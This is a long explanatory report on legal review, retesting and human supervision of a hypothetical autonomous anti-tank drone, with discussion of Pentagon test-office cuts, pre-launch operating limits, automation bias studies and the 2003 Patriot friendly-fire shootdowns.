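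A drone that kept learning during its missions would be harder to review. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might barely notice the change, although it could affect how the vehicle crosses other brown ground. Test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test. In some cases, new learning eventually replaces nearly everything from the original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Lawyers could then approve only limits on how far the system may change, because the version they examined would soon be replaced. The invented drone does not learn in flight, so it needs another review only when engineers change it or officials change its intended use.

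More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but by most counts only around 20 are publicly known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. Others may review weapons secretly or case by case. Since few states publish their findings, outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was thorough.

### When an update needs a new review

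In wartime, testers and lawyers may not have time to finish reviewing one version of a drone before the next arrives. Sofia and colleagues write that in Ukraine, the ability to revise software quickly and update how autonomous systems behave can influence battlefield outcomes within months instead of years. This is evidence that updates matter, but it does not show how often units there retrain their drones.

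Suppose that, in the worst case, the hypothetical drone's engineers release a new classifier every week to keep up with new camouflage. Repeating the 3,000 abort trials for each version would require about 430 trials a day, and the lawyers would receive 52 versions a year to review.

Delaying an update can also lead to civilian deaths. If a review holds up the harvester fix for three months, drones running the old version will keep marking harvesters until the harvest is over. But a rushed update can introduce a new mistake, which would reach every drone in the fleet within a week.

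States have not agreed on which changes require a new review, so the best-documented rules are American. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews of intended modifications, with no exemption stated there for small ones. It requires new senior policy reviews only if a change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. After the first operational tests, any change needs "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must
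 separately examine any new operating state, such as a mode in which the drone attacks without approval. Changes to how the drone moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

The table compares these rules with one a military could add, which is to agree in advance on a range of error rates and review any version that falls outside it.

| What triggers the review or retest | Classifier retrained on new pictures of the same vehicles | New mode that attacks without approval | Main weakness |
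|---|---|---|---|
| Any modification | Triggered | Triggered | Lawyers may start signing updates without reading them |
| A substantial change | Probably not triggered | Triggered | The people who made the change may be the ones who judge its size |
| A new operating state | Not triggered | Triggered | The drone can start attacking different vehicles with no new state |
| Error rates outside an agreed range | Depends on the results | Not triggered if the classifier is unchanged | Only errors that the test pictures reveal will count |

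No single rule in the table works well for both updates. A sensible approach would combine a short list of changes that always need a new legal review, including new targets, surroundings, sensors and modes, with an agreed range of error rates for everything else. The lawyers would approve the list and the range before the drone enters service, and most Friday updates could then go out after testing alone. The manual already requires American programme managers to plan which criteria will trigger new operational tests after fielding, so that plan could include the range.

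A computer can do much of the weekly testing by quickly running the new version of the software on 10,000 stored pictures, including every picture that fooled an earlier version. A few flights would then check that the software still works with the aircraft, but they would catch only obvious faults. A fault that shows up on 1 flight in 20 has a 54% chance of not appearing in 12 flights.

Testers also need to compare each update with the version that the lawyers reviewed, rather than with the previous week's version. If each weekly update is allowed to raise the false alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate can rise from 2% to 4% in 20 weeks even though every update passed its test.

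Some mistakes will still get through testing. Under the manual, testers should therefore support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version and make it possible to detect drift, which occurs when the data the system receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. A unit that sees its drones mark tractors could go back to the previous version the same day, as long as somebody had kept it on the operator's station and the old camouflage problem was less dangerous.

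Approving software piece by piece like this is still more a plan than an established practice. Sofia and colleagues call for engineers to demonstrate "incremental certification" between 2027 and 2029. Until then, a one-off check may give buyers too much confidence. For example, products reportedly go through a review before Ukraine's Brave1 market lists them, but that review would not cover a classifier the maker sent out a month later unless someone repeated the review.

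### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Someone also has to enforce the rules on retesting. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office issued the manual on AI-enabled systems. Under the directive, it also supervises standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the operational test plans of programmes it oversees, and directs much of the data collection and retesting after a weapon enters service.

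On 27 May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and to end its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions, which the law did not require and which did not help the department deploy weapons quickly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

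The office previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. On either count, well over half the civilians had to leave.

At a July 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), one speaker defended the cuts, saying that the office had become an excessive bureaucratic obstacle and that they "properly refocused the office on its original statutory purpose". Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The individual services still carry out the tests, so a smaller central office does not necessarily mean fewer test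 flights.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was more worried. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense notes a gap in electronic warfare, the field that covers jamming and on which the invented drone's abort control depends. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

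The office's staff told GAO auditors that soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff have an interest in a bigger office, but GAO's figures support at least part of their complaint. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes that were removed, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

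A cheap drone could easily be left off the list. The Pentagon uses a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier, for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 such efforts were under the office's oversight, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational testing. The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons whatever the purchasing route and whether or not they are on the list. But if a drone isn't on the list, the service that wants it would largely be judging its own tests.

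The office has recovered slightly. It had 45 authorised civilian positions by January 2026, and a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, took over on 23 March, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Congress has also required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but the Pentagon was not meeting that requirement, according to the August letter from the Office of Senator Warren. In June the office was still analysing its workload.

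In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing rules, including that programmes involve testers early and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren's office, the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 by 12 August 2026.

By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible for future reports, since AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts. It is weaker for reports that had been online for years, because any serious adversary has presumably saved copies. Warren and Representative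 Donald Norcross, the Democrats who led the letter, replied that the law requires an unclassified version and asked the Pentagon to restore the reports.

On 17 August POGO, a watchdog group, found that the links were gone but the files were still on the Pentagon's website. It published its own copies. By the end of the month, Defense News reported that readers needed a Defense Department access card to open the Pentagon's files. People outside the department can still use POGO's copies to look up older weapons, but those copies won't include test results for a drone that enters service next year.

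## Setting limits before launch

The operating limits from testing apply to every flight. A commander has to add limits for the place and day of each flight. If the drone loses its link after launch, nobody will have another chance to control what it attacks.

A commander who orders a missile strike on a particular tank has one attack to judge, but one who launches an autonomous drone doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly where and when. The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

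### Type of target

Some objects, such as tanks, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives only through their location or because the enemy uses them, or intends to use them, for military purposes. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but probably not an hour later when it carries schoolchildren, even though it looks the same. If the commander limits the drone to objects that are military by nature, the legal status of its targets is unlikely to change between launch and attack.

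The limit is a serious military disadvantage, because armies move much of their fuel and ammunition in lorries that resemble civilian ones. It also gives the enemy a reason to use more of these lorries. Even with the limit, the drone could still mistake a harvester or an armoured ambulance for a target.

### The search area

The size of the area largely determines how many civilian vehicles the drone will look at. Suppose it looks at each one once and has a 2% chance of wrongly marking it, the rate from the tests. If the looks are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of *n* civilian vehicles is

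1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This chance is about 87% for an area with 100 civilian vehicles and about 18% for an area with 10. To keep it below 5%, the commander would have to find an area with no more than two.

The unsupervised version of the drone attacks the first vehicle it marks, so if the tanks have already left, its chances of hitting a civilian vehicle are 87% and 18%. If one tank is still there and the drone meets the vehicles in random order, those chances fall to about 58% and 10% because it may find the tank first.

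A small area is only useful if the tank is still in it. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen 20 minutes earlier. After 5 minutes it could be at most 2.5 kilometres away, so the area it could be in is one-sixteenth the size. The commander therefore needs recent sightings, and has to accept that some tanks will escape across the boundary.

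The looks are not fully independent, however. A circling drone may look at each of the 10 vehicles ten times, making 100 looks in total. If every look carried a new 2% risk, the chance of at least one mistake would be 87%. But a lorry that didn't resemble a tank a minute ago probably still doesn't, so the true figure is somewhere between 18% and 87%.

Mud, smoke or low sun can also affect every vehicle at once. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1% on eight days out of nine and 10% on the ninth, when the ground is muddy. The average is still 2%. With 10 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one false mark is about 10% on a dry day and 65% on the muddy one, but a commander who looks only at the average would launch on both days.

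### Time since the last human look

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft shows an officer that a valley contains no civilian vehicles, and then one drives in every four minutes on average. After 40 minutes about 10 will have arrived, and the chance that the drone has wrongly marked at least one is again about 18%. The chance falls to about 5% if the drone must attack within 10 minutes of the officer's look, and to about 1% if it must attack within 2 minutes.

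The time limit should therefore start when a person last looked at the target area, which may be well before launch. If the valley is 18 kilometres away, the flight there takes 10 minutes, so even if someone looked at a picture taken at launch, a 10-minute limit would have run out by the time the drone arrived. Someone would have to look again using another aircraft, which the enemy might shoot down.

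Much of a loitering munition's military value comes from being able to wait for a tank to leave cover, and a short time limit gives up most of that. An enemy who learns the limit can stay hidden until it passes. But long waits also make these drones hard to predict. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for an academic group that campaigns on robotic weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a strong reason to require closer human control.

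### Number of attacks

A limit on the number of attacks prevents one bad order or one software fault from killing many people. The hypothetical drone can attack only once, so the limit applies to how many drones the commander launches. If five search the 10-vehicle area after the tanks have left, they will make about 0.9 attacks on civilian vehicles on average. Because all five run the same software, their mistakes will tend to happen together. There may be no such attacks on most days, but on others several drones may dive at the same combine harvester.

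Launching the drones one at a time would let someone check what the first one hit. However, the remaining tanks would scatter, and air defences can deal with single drones more easily than with a group.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for a numerical limit. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and attack a single target object and to destroy and deactivate itself.

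### Presence of civilians

The ICRC wants militaries to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This would be the most effective limit, because there would be no civilian vehicles for the drone to mark by mistake and no bystanders near a real tank.

Confining the drones to areas without civilians would also be the most restrictive limit, because it would rule out towns, busy roads and working farmland, where many tanks are. An enemy could exploit it by parking tanks among houses, although the law forbids using civilians as shields. A commander can sometimes empty an area by closing roads and warning people to leave, but the warning also reaches the enemy. Aerial surveillance can also miss civilians sheltering in cellars.

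The ICRC believes existing law already partly imposes this limit. In its view, sending an autonomous weapon after military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. On that reading, a commander who knew the figures could not lawfully send the drone over the 100 vehicles. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules.

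### What happens at a limit

The drone has to act before it reaches a limit. If its position may be wrong by 50 metres and it needs another 60 metres to turn, engineers should set the boundary in its software at least 110 metres inside the edge of the area the commander cleared. If no attack is permitted after 14:25, the drone must stop selecting targets about 14 seconds earlier, because a dive from 421 metres takes that long.

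When its time limit expires, the drone can fly home, land at a preset point and disarm, or blow itself up. Flying home may lead the enemy to the launch site. If the drone lands and disarms, the enemy can capture it with its software intact. Blowing it up is safe only over empty ground. The commander should choose for each flight, since the option that works best over a forest may be dangerous near a village.

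The ICRC says that an autonomous weapon that people cannot supervise and switch off must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. A 1907 treaty already required certain naval mines to become harmless if the user lost control of them. But the ICRC says that such a device does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

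### Judging proportionality before the target is known

The commander must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without knowing which tank the drone will find. Each fact behind that judgement stays reliable for only a limited time, as in this example for a launch at 14:05.

| What the commander must know | Example | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Where civilians may be during the flight | Valley empty when an officer last looked, at 14:00 | 14:25, when workers may return |
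| What else the blast could damage, including later effects | A pumping station supplies water to a town | The search area changes |
| What destroying a tank would achieve | Tanks could reach a bridge before friendly troops cross it | 15:00, when the crossing ends |
| How often the drone makes mistakes in these conditions | Tests covered dry fields, and rain is due | 14:45, when the rain starts |
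| How the enemy might deceive or disrupt it | Decoys, and jamming of satellite navigation | The next intelligence report |

The judgement is valid only until one of the facts it depends on stops being true, in this case at 14:25. If the drone may be out of contact by then, someone has to enter that time before launch. An event with no set time, such as a ceasefire, is harder to deal with. If one seems likely during the flight, the commander should choose a shorter flight or a weapon that someone can recall.

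The judgement also has to hold for the place in the area where an attack would do the most harm. If the valley contains a clinic, an attack on a tank in the clinic's car park could be excessive even if the average harm from an attack in the valley is low. The commander should exclude the clinic and its surroundings from the search area.

Some states, including France, Germany and Britain, hold that military advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole, which could seem to let a commander offset a bad strike against several good ones. The ICRC replies that even a large attack must have defined limits. A commander may consider strikes on several radars together if the aim is to disable one air-defence system. If the strikes share no such aim, the commander must weigh each one separately, so sending 50 drones after unrelated tanks across a district would require 50 sound judgements.

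A commander cannot use the drone's lack of contact as an excuse for failing to stop an attack. According to the ICRC, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use a piloted drone instead if it could do the same job and let someone stop the attack.

### Changing the limits in flight

If the link to the drone works, someone may want to change the limits after launch. Reducing the area or time can only lower the number of possible targets, so any operator should be allowed to do that immediately. Extending either one adds places or times that nobody has assessed, so the decision should be made by the commander who made the original judgement, or by a replacement who has the same information and makes a new judgement.

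Software should be able to tighten the limits but never widen them. For example, it might stop selecting targets when the light fades. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye understood the expert group's report to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised. This seems reasonable for a drone flying round a storm inside its search area. If the storm covers the whole area, the drone should abandon the mission.

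The drone also needs to verify who sent a change to its limits. Otherwise an enemy could move the search area over a village or shrink it to nothing.

### Fixed rules or the commander's judgement

The ICRC wants some of these limits in a treaty, so that a commander could not waive them. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording for two of them. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC noted that earlier UN drafts had contained the second limit but the current one did not. Neither limit is law, and the November conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

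The main argument for the ban on targeting people is that a person's status can change quickly. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to fire may look much the same to a sensor. A wounded soldier, whom the law also protects, may crawl towards the enemy for help. Soldiers have no agreed gesture for surrender that engineers could program the drone to recognise. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and criminals.

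Landmines offer some evidence that softer rules can fail. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, a large majority decided that the restrictions were still too weak for anti-personnel mines and banned them. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal, much as the invented drone would under the ICRC's proposal.

The United States has long objected to a general standard of human control. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) reports its argument that what matters is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, a fixed rule could prevent a lawful attack that a well-informed commander had good reason to order, such as a strike on a lorry full of ammunition on an empty road. But the ICRC's rule would still let the commander attack that lorry with a piloted drone. The rule would matter most when jamming made piloted drones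 useless, and under those conditions nobody could correct an autonomous drone's mistake.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule because they think that control at the planning stage alone is too permissive, especially near civilians, while strict control of every weapon would needlessly restrict missile interceptors. They propose "if-then" rules that depend on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. A person would normally choose each target, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. For example, a weapon defending a staffed base could attack unless someone stopped it.

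This approach would be stricter than the ICRC's for a drone that is out of contact, although it sounds more flexible. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out full autonomy and would require a person to approve the attack even if someone had confirmed that there were no civilians. The ICRC would accept an unsupervised attack on a tank in an empty valley if supervision was not feasible and the drone could destroy itself.

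The ICRC's proposals are also less rigid than critics suggest, because they call for limits on area and duration without giving figures. A treaty could hardly set the same time limit for a desert and a suburb. The two fixed rules on targets are easier to defend, since they concern judgements that a commander cannot reliably make in advance. The wording of the proposals still needs work, however. The ICRC lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable to allow, though its main concern seems to be software that changes during an attack. The invented drone's classifier doesn't change in flight, but a strict reader could still say that the ban on unpredictable weapons covers it.

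### Training commanders and operators

The UN expert group called for adequate operator training in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Commanders need training at least as much, since they set the limits. Just Security argues that they must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular weapon, but do not have to learn to code, just as they do not study the physics of bullets. For this drone, they should be able to estimate the civilian traffic in an area, work out the chance of a false target and say when their information will be out of date.

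Military practice may be lagging behind oversight requirements. An article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI, with no standard procedure to follow. The article suggests requiring a second authority for riskier strikes and giving the legal officer a short list of questions, including what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. A commander planning a drone flight usually has much longer, and so has less excuse for skipping such checks.

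Operators need to learn what the drone will do at each limit and how to enter the limits correctly. At the latitude of Zaporizhzhia, mistyping a longitude by 0.1 degrees moves the search area about 7.5 kilometres. One person should read the area, times, target label and software version aloud while another checks them against the signed order.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, provides ready-made land, sea and air scenarios for exercises. Militaries can use them to train legal advisers and senior decision-makers or to test their rules of engagement. The compendium deliberately gives no legal conclusions, so a military that wants to grade its officers must first agree on its own answers.

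A certificate of attendance doesn't show that the training worked, so examiners could give each commander 12 flight plans, six sound and six with a hidden flaw, such as a three-hour-old picture or a wheat field in August. They should count both the flawed plans that the commander approves and the sound ones that the commander rejects, because someone who rejects all 12 would catch every flaw without having learned anything. They could also ask how likely the drone is to mistake at least one of 100 civilian vehicles for a target. A commander who answers 2% needs more training.

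Examiners can test operators by pausing a recorded flight just before the drone reaches a limit and asking what it will do next. They should repeat both tests after a few months, and after any software update that changes the answers. The orders that commanders sign afterwards are also useful evidence. If nearly all of these orders still give the drone its full 40 minutes, the commanders are probably accepting the default setting.

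## Supervising the drone in flight and stopping an attack

A commander who sets a drone's limits before launch cannot foresee everything that will happen during the flight, such as a bus turning off the main road. If the drone has a radio link, an operator can watch for such changes and stop the attack. Puscas describes the operator's controls as a backup for when other limits fail or events on the ground make the plan out of date. These controls work only if the operator has information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to think, and the authority to stop the attack. The link must also be working, and the drone must have something safe to do instead.

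The drone's own camera provides less of that information as the drone approaches its target. With a lens that covers 10 degrees, the picture is 175 metres wide when the target is 1,000 metres away, but 35 metres wide at 200 metres. A bus 60 metres to the side of a tank drops out of the picture while the drone is still nearly 700 metres away. To follow the bus, the operator needs a second camera with its own link, perhaps on another drone circling higher up.

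The operator must be able to stop the attack without asking anyone, since a call to an officer could take longer than the drone's dive. Other people may also need to stop it, such as a soldier who can see the target from the ground. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. People on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, an account of the Navy's investigation. The Navy partly blamed a lack of "forceful backup" from colleagues, who should have challenged the mistake. An order to stop a drone's attack should go straight to the control station as a signal, so that it doesn't depend on someone hearing a voice on the radio.

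### Approval and veto

An operator may have to approve each attack (in the loop) or may only be able to veto it (on the loop). If the operator does not respond, the attack goes ahead only if the operator is on the loop.

A late answer is also easier to remedy under approval than under a veto, which cannot stop the attack if it arrives after the explosion. A drone awaiting approval can turn away, circle for a minute and request approval again, although by then the tank may have reached cover or air defences may have found the drone.

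In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Sharkey ranks five levels of control. At the highest level, a person examines the target and its surroundings and decides whether to attack. At the second, a person chooses from a computer's list of possible targets, which Sharkey would accept only if the person has enough time and attention to judge each one. Sharkey rejects the other three: approving a single target chosen by the computer, having a short time to veto it, and having no say. Sharkey argues that a veto undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead even if the operator is still in doubt.

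The objection to having operators only approve targets rests on an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This is a good reason not to treat an approval button as proof of control, but Sharkey's ranking seems too strict for a slow drone, because an operator with half a minute and a clear picture can examine a single suggestion properly. Choosing from a list of targets may not be much better than approving one, since Sharkey acknowledges that people tend to pick whatever the computer ranks first.

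### How long the operator has

Suppose the invented drone selects a vehicle 1,000 metres away, well beyond the 421-metre minimum in its written requirements. At 30 metres a second, it arrives in 33 seconds. The video takes a fraction of a second to reach the operator and the drone takes 0.7 seconds to respond to a command, so delays take up about 1 second. In the last 3 seconds before impact, the drone can no longer turn away and stay clear of the target, which leaves the operator about 29 seconds to decide whether to stop the attack.

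In this time, the operator has to notice the alert, find the vehicle on the screen, decide what it is, look for people nearby and press the control. If the camera can't distinguish a tank from a combine harvester until the drone is 600 metres away, the operator can't check the label for the first 13 seconds and has only about 16 left.

If four drones under one operator select targets at the same moment, the operator has about 7 seconds for each. Switching between videos also takes time, because the operator must work out where the new drone is and what its camera is showing. If each of the three switches takes 2 seconds, just under 6 seconds remain for each target.

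Suppose instead that the operator takes ten seconds over each decision and always gets it right, which leaves time to examine only two of the four vehicles. On the busy road from earlier, where slightly more than half the marked vehicles are civilian, about one of the two unexamined vehicles will be civilian. Under a veto, the drone destroys it. Under approval, the drone attacks neither unexamined vehicle, so the civilian survives and about one tank escapes, at least for now. The choice between approval and veto therefore matters most when the operator is overloaded, which is also when commanders are most tempted to choose the veto.

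### How many drones one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before moving on to the next. If a drone can search alone for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one person can handle, is (300 + 30) / 30 = 11.

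That figure assumes that the drones need attention one after another. It also leaves the operator no spare time, since 11 visits of 30 seconds fill the whole five and a half minutes. The operator can often delay attending to a searching drone for a short time, but not a diving one.

Attacks will coincide even if each drone finds its target at a random moment in its 40-minute flight. The chance that at least two of *n* drones start their 29-second decision periods within 29 seconds of each other is

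1 − (1 − (*n* − 1) × 29 / 2,400)ⁿ.

The chance is about 14% for 4 drones and about 76% for 11. An operator who needs ten seconds for each decision can handle two overlapping attacks but not quite three.

Eleven drones sent after one column of tanks will probably find it at about the same time, rather than at random moments, and the operator could then examine only two of the 11 targets before the last abort point. A limit on how many drones may attack at once would protect the operator's time better than a limit on how many may fly. For example, the control station could let two drones begin an attack and make the others wait, though this would give the remaining tanks time to scatter.

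### Why operators agree with the machine

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later used with West Point cadets. Each participant judged ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each, about as long as the operator has with four simultaneous attacks.

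Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course may therefore make operators more deferential, though people who choose to learn about AI may also differ in other ways.

These percentages count changes to right and wrong answers alike, so they are not error rates. In five practice rounds without advice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser.

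Kahn and colleagues also report the West Point results separately for wrong and right AI advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and comparable civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and experience with AI. Both groups failed to follow right advice much more often, and at nearly the same rate. Kahn and colleagues can't tell how much of this was due to distrust of the AI and how much to participants' confidence in their first answer.

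The cadets' result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how safe the drone's operator would be. The cadets had to identify the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas the operator sees a box labelled "armoured vehicle" from the start. A designer could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the operator has named the vehicle. This would take a few seconds, so the operator would have time to do it at 1,000 metres but not at 421 metres.

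The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, in which people act on wrong advice. It did not measure how often people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Under a veto, the second failure is more dangerous, because a wrong attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

More reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on automation when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied. For example, an operator who has spent a month flying drones over an evacuated valley, where nearly every mark the software made was right, will have learned to agree with it. If the unit then moves to a busy road, half the marks are wrong, even though the software and screen are the same.

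People can also err by disbelieving a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. Operators therefore need to know when to doubt the machine, which is harder to teach than general suspicion.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision involve Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes.

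In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide and followed their rules, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry.

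The battery's crew had a minute, twice as long as the drone's operator has, but they lacked the information to use it well. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded one of the codes for querying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

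The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited to fire. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command gave more weight to the lack of a working transponder. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but a safe system should not depend on a single device in someone else's aircraft.

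Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as examples of what happens when operators have only a short time to veto an attack. The Tornado case is a poor example because, according to the British summary, the crew chose to launch. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both incidents, but if the British account is right, human approval also failed as a safeguard, because the crew lacked the information and training to question the system.

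On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's explanation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

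Hawley gives a different account. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. A drone's operator needs both independent confirmation, the remedy on Central Command's account, and a control whose effect nobody can misunderstand, the remedy on Hawley's.

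Matching reports can mislead people even when no automation is involved. In 2009 Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, authorised an attack after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Two Rangers were wounded in the attack. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos still argues for keeping people in lethal decisions on the ground, with machines helping to flag contradictions. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where targets are easier to tell apart, but the Patriot cases are a warning against relying on that.

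Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the war, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advised the defence secretary, noted that with so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare mistake could become likely. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were of real missiles, a precision of 82%, which is much better than that of the hypothetical drone on the busy road. The board found that Patriot worked largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and called for more operator control.

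After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, and that Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that the Army later added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the software that identifies aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

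Training changed less. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Army had admitted in a briefing that some of the officers' skills in tracking all aircraft had atrophied over 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Trainees now practise cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still too short, soldiers moved on before they became experts, and similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

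### What happens after the operator says stop

An operator may hesitate to abort an attack if they don't know where the drone will go next. The drone will still be carrying a warhead at 30 metres a second, and turning away from a tank could take it over a crowd. Before each dive, the software should choose an escape path inside the approved area and show it on the operator's screen. If there is no safe path, the drone should not begin the dive.

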